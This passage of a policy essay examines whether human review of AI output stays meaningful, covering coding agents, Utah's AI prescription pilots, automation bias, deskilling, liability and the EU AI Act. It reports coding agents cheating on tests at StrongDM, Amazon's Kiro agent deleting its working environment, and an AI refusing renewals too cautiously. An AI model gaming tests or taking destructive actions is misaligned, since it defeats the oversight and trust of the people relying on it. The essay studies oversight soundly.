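This is also the hardest stage to reverse. Suppose agents have written 5,000 lines of code every working day for a year. A person who reads 400 lines an hour for six hours a day would need more than two years to read it all, even if they ignored any code written in the meantime. A firm in that position could bring back review for its most sensitive code, but would probably have to trust or replace the rest.

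### Evidence of safety or pressure for speed

Review sometimes lapses without anyone deciding to withdraw it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, cites data from Faros AI, which followed 22,000 developers as their teams came to use AI heavily. The median review time rose more than fivefold, and the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3 percent. Faros sells products to such teams, so it has an interest in showing a problem, but the pattern is what one would expect if reviewers could not keep up with the growth in code output. Teams with disciplined engineering practices fared no better than others. Osmani suggests basing the amount of review on what would happen if the code failed, how long it will remain in use and how many people need to understand it.

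StrongDM made a deliberate decision, but on little evidence. The team had seen AI models improve at long coding jobs in late 2024. On its first day in July 2025, it adopted a hands-off rule, which McCarthy calls a hunch, and it developed the scenarios after agents had begun to cheat on its tests. The scenarios may work well, but outsiders cannot tell from McCarthy's essay because it does not compare the number of bugs or security failures with what human reviewers would have let through.

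Anthropic tested auto mode for several months before making it the default and published the results, including unflattering ones. It also had reason to hurry, because it wanted agents to run for hours without interruption and users had already been switching approval off. The tests show whether the automated check is better than a typical user who clicks through requests. A company in less of a hurry might also have tested whether fewer, clearer requests would make users more careful, especially since users already reject the agent's plans far more often than its individual actions.

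Utah's earlier pilot shows that even a planned program can be hard to interpret. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has handled prescription renewals for 191 common drugs. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients as they came in and the next 1,000 retrospectively. Seven months later, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians were still reviewing every case. This may be because the state was being careful or because few patients had signed up.

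Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals Doctronic's system recommended. The company also reports 97 percent, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first physician or a second one approved it. But the second physician looked only at cases the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. A fairer test would also send some approved cases to a second physician, who might object to a few of them.

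Fierce Healthcare also reports that physicians will check only 10 percent of cases in the second phase, which sounds looser than reviewing the next 1,000 patients. The two accounts may describe the same plan in different words. If the plan changed, the public would need to know when and why to judge whether the change followed from the results.

A useful record would therefore begin before the first patient or the first line of code. It would state what results the system must achieve before review loosens, and what results would make review stricter again. Another Utah pilot has at least set conditions for loosening review. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that a clinician must review the first 250 requests handled by the company Legion Health, and that Legion must also reach a set standard. The standard is needed because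 a count alone would let a system advance after 250 poor decisions.

The record would then give the date of each change, the errors found by then, how serious they were, who found them, and how long work was waiting for review. If a firm loosened review soon after the queue grew, while its error rate was unchanged or unknown, it was probably responding to pressure for speed. If it kept a long queue until the system had met the standard, evidence probably mattered more. Utah already expects companies to publish part of this record. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks for quarterly public reports that give a pilot's current phase and the dates it changed phase.

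It also matters who keeps the record. Doctronic's early results came from its own physicians, though the state has since begun an independent review. Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and called for its suspension in a letter of April 20 (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*). The state let the pilot continue and set up a joint working group with the board. In October, the state approved three more health pilots that could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). It announced outside evaluators at the same time (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

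Those evaluators could look at how companies respond to different kinds of error. When Doctronic's system declined to renew a prescription, physicians considered it overly cautious 31 percent of the time, and one of the company's founders said it could adjust the system to approve more. That change may be right, since going without medicine also harms patients. But physicians also initially withheld approval from 9 percent of the renewals the system recommended, and the company's second reviewer overruled them in most of those cases. An outside physician who reviewed the same cases without knowing either earlier decision could help show whether the system was too cautious, too permissive, or both.

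## Whether the remaining reviewers still catch errors

A firm can keep every reviewer and still lose the protection they provide if the amount of work they have to check grows. A reviewer with six hours a day can give 12 code changes 30 minutes each. If coding agents raise the number of changes to 96, each gets less than four minutes.

If the reviewer keeps spending half an hour on each change, the queue grows by 84 a day. After a five-day week, 420 changes are waiting, which is seven weeks of work. The human speed limit still holds, and everyone can see it because the work is late. If the reviewer clears all 96 each day instead, the delay disappears. Every change still has a person's approval and the firm's rules haven't changed, but review is now nominal unless the changes have become much easier to check.

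The reviewer could also read 12 changes carefully and openly let the rest through. Anthropic does something similar when it monitors its own agents. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week. AI systems filter and summarize the flags, and people then read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Those people may read carefully, but they depend on the filter to pick the right 50.

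Reviewers who are short of time don't always use it well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI system had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answers the system was likely to misgrade, or concentrate on borderline cases.

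Giving reviewers more time will not help much if they accept whatever the machine suggests, have stopped paying attention or can no longer do the work themselves. Researchers have studied all three problems, mostly in medicine, where they can often find out later whether the reviewer or the machine was right.

### Relying on a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

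| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment can't show how often this happens in hospitals, because real products make far fewer errors and no patient's health depended on these ratings. A more accurate product would mislead doctors on fewer scans, but they might trust it more.

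A machine can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In another experiment Sánchez describes, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 breast scans with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The AI could still help overall. If it missed 10 of every 100 cancers, the readers would find about 3 fewer of those 10. They would more than make up for that if the prompts raised their detection rate on the other 90 by 4 percentage points.

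People who check code also depend heavily on visible signs of trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed a check, and sometimes contained a defect that passed every check. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

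Training does not reliably prevent the problem. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. In a separate experiment, wrong advice misled physicians about as much whether they believed it came from AI or a human expert. A second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict may therefore add less protection than a firm expects.

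### Looking for errors that rarely appear

Reviewers who distrust the machine may still miss its errors because they see so few of them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for a target. People missed 7 percent of targets when half the trials contained one, 16 percent when one trial in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

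Professionals show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 together. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the ordinary work than in the later session. These experiments tested rarity rather than tiredness, but anyone who checks a reliable AI system also sees long runs of work with no errors.

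If Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates applied to code review, a reviewer who spent half an hour on each of 1,000 changes would get these results:

| Faulty changes in 1,000 | Faults caught | Faults missed | Hours of review per fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 465 | 35 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 84 | 16 | 6 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 71 |

The better machine still makes the firm safer, since only 3 faults get through instead of 35. But the reviewer now works more than sixty times as long for each fault caught. The firm should probably give the reviewer other work if the seven faults in the last row are spelling mistakes, but 500 hours of review may be worthwhile if one of them would delete the customer database.

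*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, similarly argues that checking can become more expensive as AI becomes more accurate. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that firms must pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as errors become rarer. Higher pay has limits, because even a motivated supervisor can check only so much in a day.

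### Losing the skill to judge

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen, and used it for some examinations but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after.

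The 19 doctors were all experienced. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This was an observational study, so the drop may have other causes. The centers did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening program, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have been more rushed, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds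 that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which patients in the second period were examined without AI.

Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before it arrived, though the difference could be due to chance. The AI may have been partly making up for skill that it had eroded, or the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

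A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent afterward. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9 and 36.3 percent. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

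The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers retested them, whereas the Polish doctors were still switching between working with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced doctors in their study also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so a modest loss is hard to rule out.

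The two studies are more consistent with a temporary lapse in people used to having help than with a permanent loss of skill. Even a temporary lapse could harm patients when the AI fails. Neither study can show what happens to doctors who learn the job with AI from the start and never build the skill.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues sum up these problems by claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators who lose practice because a machine does their work are least prepared when it needs help. An AI agent makes this worse because its overseer also has to follow a rapid stream of plans, tool choices and results.

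As evidence, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on automation bias, loss of skill and declining vigilance. In one study, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Another found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. However, much of this evidence concerns people who use AI to get work done, and someone who lets a model write an essay isn't trying to catch its mistakes. The evidence gives good reason to worry about overseers but does not establish that overseeing agents, by itself, makes people worse at overseeing them.

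Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor review could make the agents harder to review. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts the approval as a success when training the next version. Training then favors plans that are easy to skim, whether or not they are sound. They present this loop as a possibility and do not measure how often it happens.

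Their proposed remedies address each kind of decline. To reduce reliance on the agent, reviewers can write down their own judgment before they see its recommendation. Firms can also choose reviewers who don't benefit from approval. Breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts help reviewers stay attentive, as does grouping related actions so that they can judge them together. Regular work without AI maintains their skill.

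Most of these remedies take time away from review. If the reviewer who can check 12 changes a day spends one half-hour slot on a planted error and two on unaided work, only nine slots remain for real changes. A firm losing customers to a faster rival will find it hard to give up a quarter of its reviewing capacity for a benefit it may not see for years.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people act on a search engine's results themselves, while an agent asks them to authorize its actions. They also consider the objection that better displays will solve the problem, and agree that displays can help but doubt that displays are enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) supports that doubt. It tested a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found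 errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Fewer human readings and more cancers found

The strongest evidence that fewer human checks can work better comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to AI-supported screening, in which the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and helped them detect cancers. Sánchez reports the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results on missed cancers.

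| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |

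Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were visible on the earlier scan and some grew later. Their rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but chance could explain this, since the confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and it did. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings with AI, with no sign that they missed more cancers. They found about one cancer for every 180 readings in the AI group and one for every 410 in the standard group.

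The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and some of the additional cancers might never have harmed anyone. It also doesn't show how well these radiologists would read scans without AI after ten years of using it. But *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that screening programs in Denmark and Germany also found more cancers with AI, and that the Danish readers' workload fell by a third.

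The trial supports using machines to decide where a second person should look, but not removing people entirely, since at least one radiologist read each scan. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to a specific spot that a doctor can quickly check. A diagnosis in fluent prose is harder to check, because the doctor has to redo much of the reasoning. This could explain why access to the language model GPT-4 raised physicians' scores on complex written cases only from 74 to 76 percent, although the model alone scored 92 percent, but nobody has tested that explanation directly.

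Legal review offers some evidence that reviewers working with AI still catch errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked the paperwork for court rulings against defendants, with and without an AI assistant that provided citations. The assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. With it, they made 62 percent fewer errors about one of the debt balances, a fact that a person can look up in the file.

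### Measuring whether review works

The number of human checks is a poor measure of safety. The Swedish radiologists found more cancers with fewer readings, while a programmer who approves 96 changes a day may catch fewer faults than one who approves 12. Reviewers' confidence is not a much better measure, since many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were confident while missing defects.

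A firm can test its reviewers by planting known errors in the work they review and counting how many they catch, as long as someone removes the missed ones before they do harm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, recommends this measure, and Evans and colleagues showed that a busy hospital can use it. The test is slow, however, because a small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. Planting errors more often would give a faster but misleading result, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common.

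Planted errors may not improve review by themselves. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) ran two laboratory experiments comparing the use of planted cases with the usual practice of having two people read each scan. They found no convincing evidence that planted cases made participants better at telling tumors from healthy tissue.

The override rate, the share of the machine's decisions that reviewers reject, is useful only alongside the machine's error rate. If a machine gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong and the reviewer overrides 10, the reviewer has caught at most a fifth of the errors. If the machine gets only 10 wrong, the same 10 overrides could mean that the reviewer caught every error or rejected ten correct decisions. High approval rates among users of coding agents also need to be compared with the agents' error rates.

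Time per decision is the easiest of these measures to collect, since most review software already records it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the median review time with the time available for each decision, which should be longer than a competent reviewer needs. Mitchell and colleagues would also look for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the work gets more complex. In the example of the 96 changes, review times would show the problem on the first day, while the approval records don't show it.

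Firms can also learn from real errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record how serious each defect was and whether people found it during review, after review but before release, or after release. If serious defects increasingly turn up after release, review is probably getting weaker or the work is getting harder to check. This measure is slow, and it leaves out defects that nobody has found yet.

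Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such measures for surveillance, and that a measure tends to become less informative once people are judged by it. For example, a reviewer who has to average ten minutes per change can leave the review window open while doing something else. Planted errors are harder to game, as long as reviewers cannot tell them from real ones.

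## What gives firms a reason to keep people

As in the two-firm example, a firm has more reason to pay for planted errors and regular practice without AI when it bears a large share of the harm from a failure. That share depends on how much the failure damages the firm's own business, whether customers leave, and what consequences courts, insurers and licensing boards impose on the firm or its staff.

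Firms already automate less than they could. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Anthropic research from early 2026, which found that AI could in theory handle 94 percent of tasks in software and mathematics, but people were automating only about 33 percent. Anthropic lists legal constraints among the causes, but the figures don't show how much of the gap they explain, as opposed to ordinary slowness in adopting new tools.

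### The firm's own losses

A firm bears some losses even when no law makes it liable. If an online shop's checkout fails, the shop loses sales. Suppose the shop earns $1 million in profit an hour and a faulty code change stops sales for six hours, losing it $6 million. A second review that costs $100 per change would pay for itself if it prevented one such outage in every 60,000 changes. The real loss is somewhat smaller because some customers come back the next day.

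A firm can also use these losses to judge how much review it can drop. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Code team looks for the least human review time that doesn't raise the number of incidents or changes it has to undo. That works for failures the team notices. But a change that overcharged a few customers might cause no incident for months, and the team could cut the review that would have caught it without seeing either number rise.

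### Amazon after its outages

In mid-December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. Insiders told the Financial Times, according to GeekWire, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions rather than the AI, and said the problem affected only a tool that customers use to track their spending. The Stack reports that Amazon nevertheless introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", without specifying who counted as a peer.

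Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one in which shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind the site, had told staff about a new rule. It would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on their AI-assisted changes, according to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026).

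Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It acknowledges that in one incident an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, but says none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

Internal documents give a different impression. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a paper for the meeting about the outages, and that only the earlier one named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents. CNBC obtained a note in which Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that required engineers to document each change and get two reviews before releasing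 it.

Amazon's denial is consistent with the reset, which requires two reviews for every change to a critical system, whether or not the engineer used AI. The denial is harder to reconcile with the reported sign-off rule, unless Treadwell proposed that rule and Amazon did not adopt it. The evidence that Amazon tightened review of its critical systems is therefore stronger than the evidence that it singled out AI-assisted work.

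It is also unclear whether any of the extra review lasted. A 90-day reset that began in March would have ended in June, but Amazon says it never had a sign-off rule, so it cannot announce that one has ended. In later statements, its leaders favored less friction. In Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, an interview from June, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said development teams were spending more time "babysitting deployments" because release systems had not caught up with AI, and that Amazon was working on a fix. Garman does not run the retail site, but an October memo to engineers across Amazon came from that side of the company. As presented in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), the memo urges engineers to use AI in their daily work and warns that fixed definitions of good practice would soon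 look antiquated.

The memo recommends that Amazon judge engineers by long-term outcomes, but acknowledges that these are slow to appear and hard to measure. Outages are quick to appear and easy to measure, which probably explains why Amazon responded within days. Amazon also concentrated the extra reviews on systems whose failure would cost it sales. A firm whose errors mostly hurt strangers would have less reason to do the same.

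### Customers who want someone to answer

Firms can lose customers if their review is poor, and business customers can require human approval in their contracts. Customers may also want more than accuracy. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives the example of a teacher who extends a failing student's deadlines after learning that the student has been caring for siblings. A grading system that applied the same standard to everyone would miss this, and some people will pay more to deal with someone who can consider their circumstances.

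But customers also like speed. Garman told Platformer about an insurance company that used to have a backlog of 60 to 90 days of claims. With AI agents it pays much faster, and it is winning new business. Customers may not care whether anyone read their claim if it goes through in a day. They will care a great deal if the agent wrongly refuses it, but by then they have already bought the policy.

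The person at risk may not be the customer. Amazon sells an AI recruiter that interviews job candidates by voice with no person involved. Employers choose whether to buy it, and a candidate who would rather talk to a person can only look for work elsewhere.

### What courts can make a firm pay

Liability law can cover people who never chose to deal with the firm. Under the law of negligence, someone who causes harm has to pay for it if they failed to take reasonable care. American courts often define reasonable care with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, which Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies to AI. A firm is negligent if it skips a precaution and

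B < P × L

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss.

Suppose a firm's reviewers cost $1 million a year and prevent a failure that would otherwise have a 2 percent chance of happening each year and would do $100 million of damage. The expected harm is $2 million a year, so the firm would be negligent to drop the reviewers and would owe the full $100 million after a failure. But if the firm is worth only $20 million, it cannot lose more than that. Its expected loss is then $400,000 a year, less than the reviewers cost, so it saves money by dropping them.

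The problem gets worse as disasters get rarer and larger. In each row below the expected harm is $2 million a year, and the firm is worth $20 million:

| Damage from one failure | Chance per year | Firm's expected loss per year | Private share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20 percent | $2 million | 100 percent |
| $100 million | 2 percent | $400,000 | 20 percent |
| $1 billion | 0.2 percent | $40,000 | 2 percent |

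The firm has a reason to pay for its reviewers only in the first row. Liability therefore gives firms the least reason to prevent rare and enormous losses, which are also the best justification for making an AI system wait for a person. A richer firm has more to lose, but it can hand its riskiest work to a small contractor with less to lose.

Liability also fails if nobody can connect the harm to the firm. If victims can prove their case after only one failure in four, the expected loss in the first row falls from $2 million to $500,000, and the reviewers then cost the firm more than they save it. A court could make up for this by awarding four times the damage whenever a victim wins, but the firm would then owe $40 million and could pay only half.

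The EU has made such cases easier to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If an AI system's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove that the system was defective and caused the harm, a court can presume that it was and did. The company then has to produce evidence against the presumption. This helps only people who suspect that an AI system harmed them.

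Negligence law can also encourage nominal review. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for all the harm it does, however careful it was, so it gains from any review that catches errors. Under negligence, it pays only if a court finds that it was careless. If the court accepts an employee's click on "approve" as enough care, nominal review protects the firm from liability just as well as real review does, and costs less.

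Htin still prefers negligence, partly because strict liability could make open-source developers pay for every misuse of their work. Htin wants courts to look at what the reviewer could actually do, and to treat a "warm body" with no influence over the result as a failure of care. Sometimes no reviewer could do much. A doctor cannot check the output of an AI tool that a hospital bought because it detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see. Htin would therefore presume that a developer was negligent after an unexplained harm unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognized safety standard. Texas already shields developers who follow such standards. This protection gives them a clear reason to comply, but no extra reason to catch errors the standard doesn't cover.

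A reviewer can be useful to a firm as someone to blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, though Uber still had to settle with the family. Htin calls a person in this position a "liability sponge". A firm that expects its reviewers to absorb part of the blame may keep them even if they rarely prevent an accident.

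### Insurance and licenses

Compulsory insurance can partly solve the problem of firms that cannot pay. If the firm in the second row had to carry $100 million of cover, an insurer would charge it at least $2 million a year if it had no reviewers. The premium would be much lower with reviewers, and the firm would keep them if the difference were more than $1 million. Htin points out that insurers also see claims from many firms, so they can recognize patterns of failure that a single firm might miss or hide.

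This works only if the insurer can tell real review from nominal review. If it can't, the firm pays the same premium for either, and insurance weakens the case for reviewers because the insurer now pays for mistakes. An insurer could ask for the results of planted-error tests, much as it might inspect a factory's sprinklers, but it would still have little evidence for pricing a failure that has never happened. One faulty AI model could also cause losses at thousands of insured firms on the same day, so insurers have good reason to cap their cover or exclude AI failures.

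A licensed professional risks losing the right to do the job, which the firm cannot compensate for. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a court filing that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. The fine was small, but the lawyers' names were in the newspapers for weeks. A lawyer has to sign such a filing, so the court knew immediately whom to ask about it.

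Most programmers have no license to lose, and where licenses are required, they do more to ensure that a professional signs off than that they review the work carefully. One doctor can sign far more prescriptions than they can think about. Licensing can also leave the individual with blame that belongs to the firm or agency. Htin describes social workers who use risk-scoring software in child welfare cases. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child is hurt, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates.

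Licensing keeps people in place by forbidding firms to work without them, whereas insurance puts a price on doing so. Licensing can therefore keep reviewers in their jobs after their work has stopped being useful, which was Schulman's complaint about subway conductors. A state can also lift the requirement at any time, as Utah did for acne prescriptions.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and border control, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires providers, usually the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop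 the system.

This duty concerns design because it covers what a person *can* do, rather than what someone must do each time. A hiring tool with clear explanations and a working stop button could satisfy it even if the tool ranked 10,000 applicants before anybody looked. Article 26 adds that an organization using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But neither article generally requires a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. The main exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law exempts the police or border authorities.

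Putting the duty on the provider makes sense, since a bank cannot add a stop button to software it cannot alter. It also means that Article 14 preserves the option of human review without imposing much of a human speed limit. Whether anyone uses that option depends on the organization that runs the system. Corrêa and colleagues argue that the Act gives too little guidance on how that organization should arrange oversight and how long the oversight should last. They also warn that the explanations the Act requires could lead overseers to rely on the system too much.

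Breaches can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover (for most firms, whichever is higher). Authorities can impose them even if no victim has traced the harm, which fills one of the gaps in liability law. But the fines are for a badly designed system or an untrained overseer, not for each error the overseer misses.

Firms do not face these fines yet. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems defined by their use, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products, The National Law Review reported in July. A developer planning a product for 2028 still has to prepare, but a company that wants to remove people from its hiring process this winter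 has about a year before Article 14 applies.

### Whether a required reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green (2021) thinks rules that require human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly cannot do the overseeing expected of them. He also found that, because the policies promise a safeguard that doesn't work, they make it acceptable for governments to use flawed algorithms and let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

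In a hypothetical city, caseworkers get 50 of every 1,000 benefit decisions wrong. A vendor offers an algorithm that gets 100 wrong, and the city would normally turn it down. But the law allows such algorithms if a caseworker approves each decision, so the city buys it. If the caseworkers, now short of time, catch only 20 of the 100 errors, 80 people get the wrong decision instead of 50. Every step is legal, and when somebody complains, the city can point to the caseworker who approved the decision.

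The argument depends on what would have happened without the rule. If the city would have bought the algorithm anyway and run it alone, requiring a caseworker reduces the errors from 100 to 80. Green's objection is strongest where a promise of human review persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise have blocked.

European data protection law gives private firms a similar opening. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but according to a critical essay in Tech Policy Press, companies can avoid those limits just by setting up a human review department. The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed this loophole. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, it held that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A bank may therefore still be subject to the limits if the employee who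 reviews its decisions nearly always follows the score.

Green would instead require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process. In the city's case, a trial would compare caseworkers alone with caseworkers using the algorithm. The city would probably detect the difference between 5 and 8 percent with 1,000 decisions in each group, but chance variation would usually hide it with only 100.

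Corrêa and colleagues accept many of the same objections to human overseers, but say an extra safeguard still seems preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. Htin proposes ways to make the safeguard work. For example, a judge using a risk score would have to enter their own reasoning before seeing the score, and hospital staff would practice on cases where the AI had gone wrong. These proposals are compatible with Green's, since an agency could test whether they reduce errors, but they would be a poor substitute for the test because a sensible design can still fail.

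Testing first has drawbacks too. It delays systems that would have helped, and a result from a quiet month may not hold once caseworkers have twice as many decisions to check, so the agency would have to repeat the test. Private firms also have no electorate to approve their plans, so a regulator would have to do it. Still, lawmakers who skip the test are guessing, and many continue to skip it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, in both the White House's policy framework and new state bills.

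### The person who walked ahead of the engine

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 held steam engines on public roads to a person's walking pace. The engines damaged the road surface and frightened horses. Each needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders, help horses past and signal the driver to stop when necessary. The Act also limited speed to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, so a twelve-mile journey took at least three hours even if the engine could go faster.

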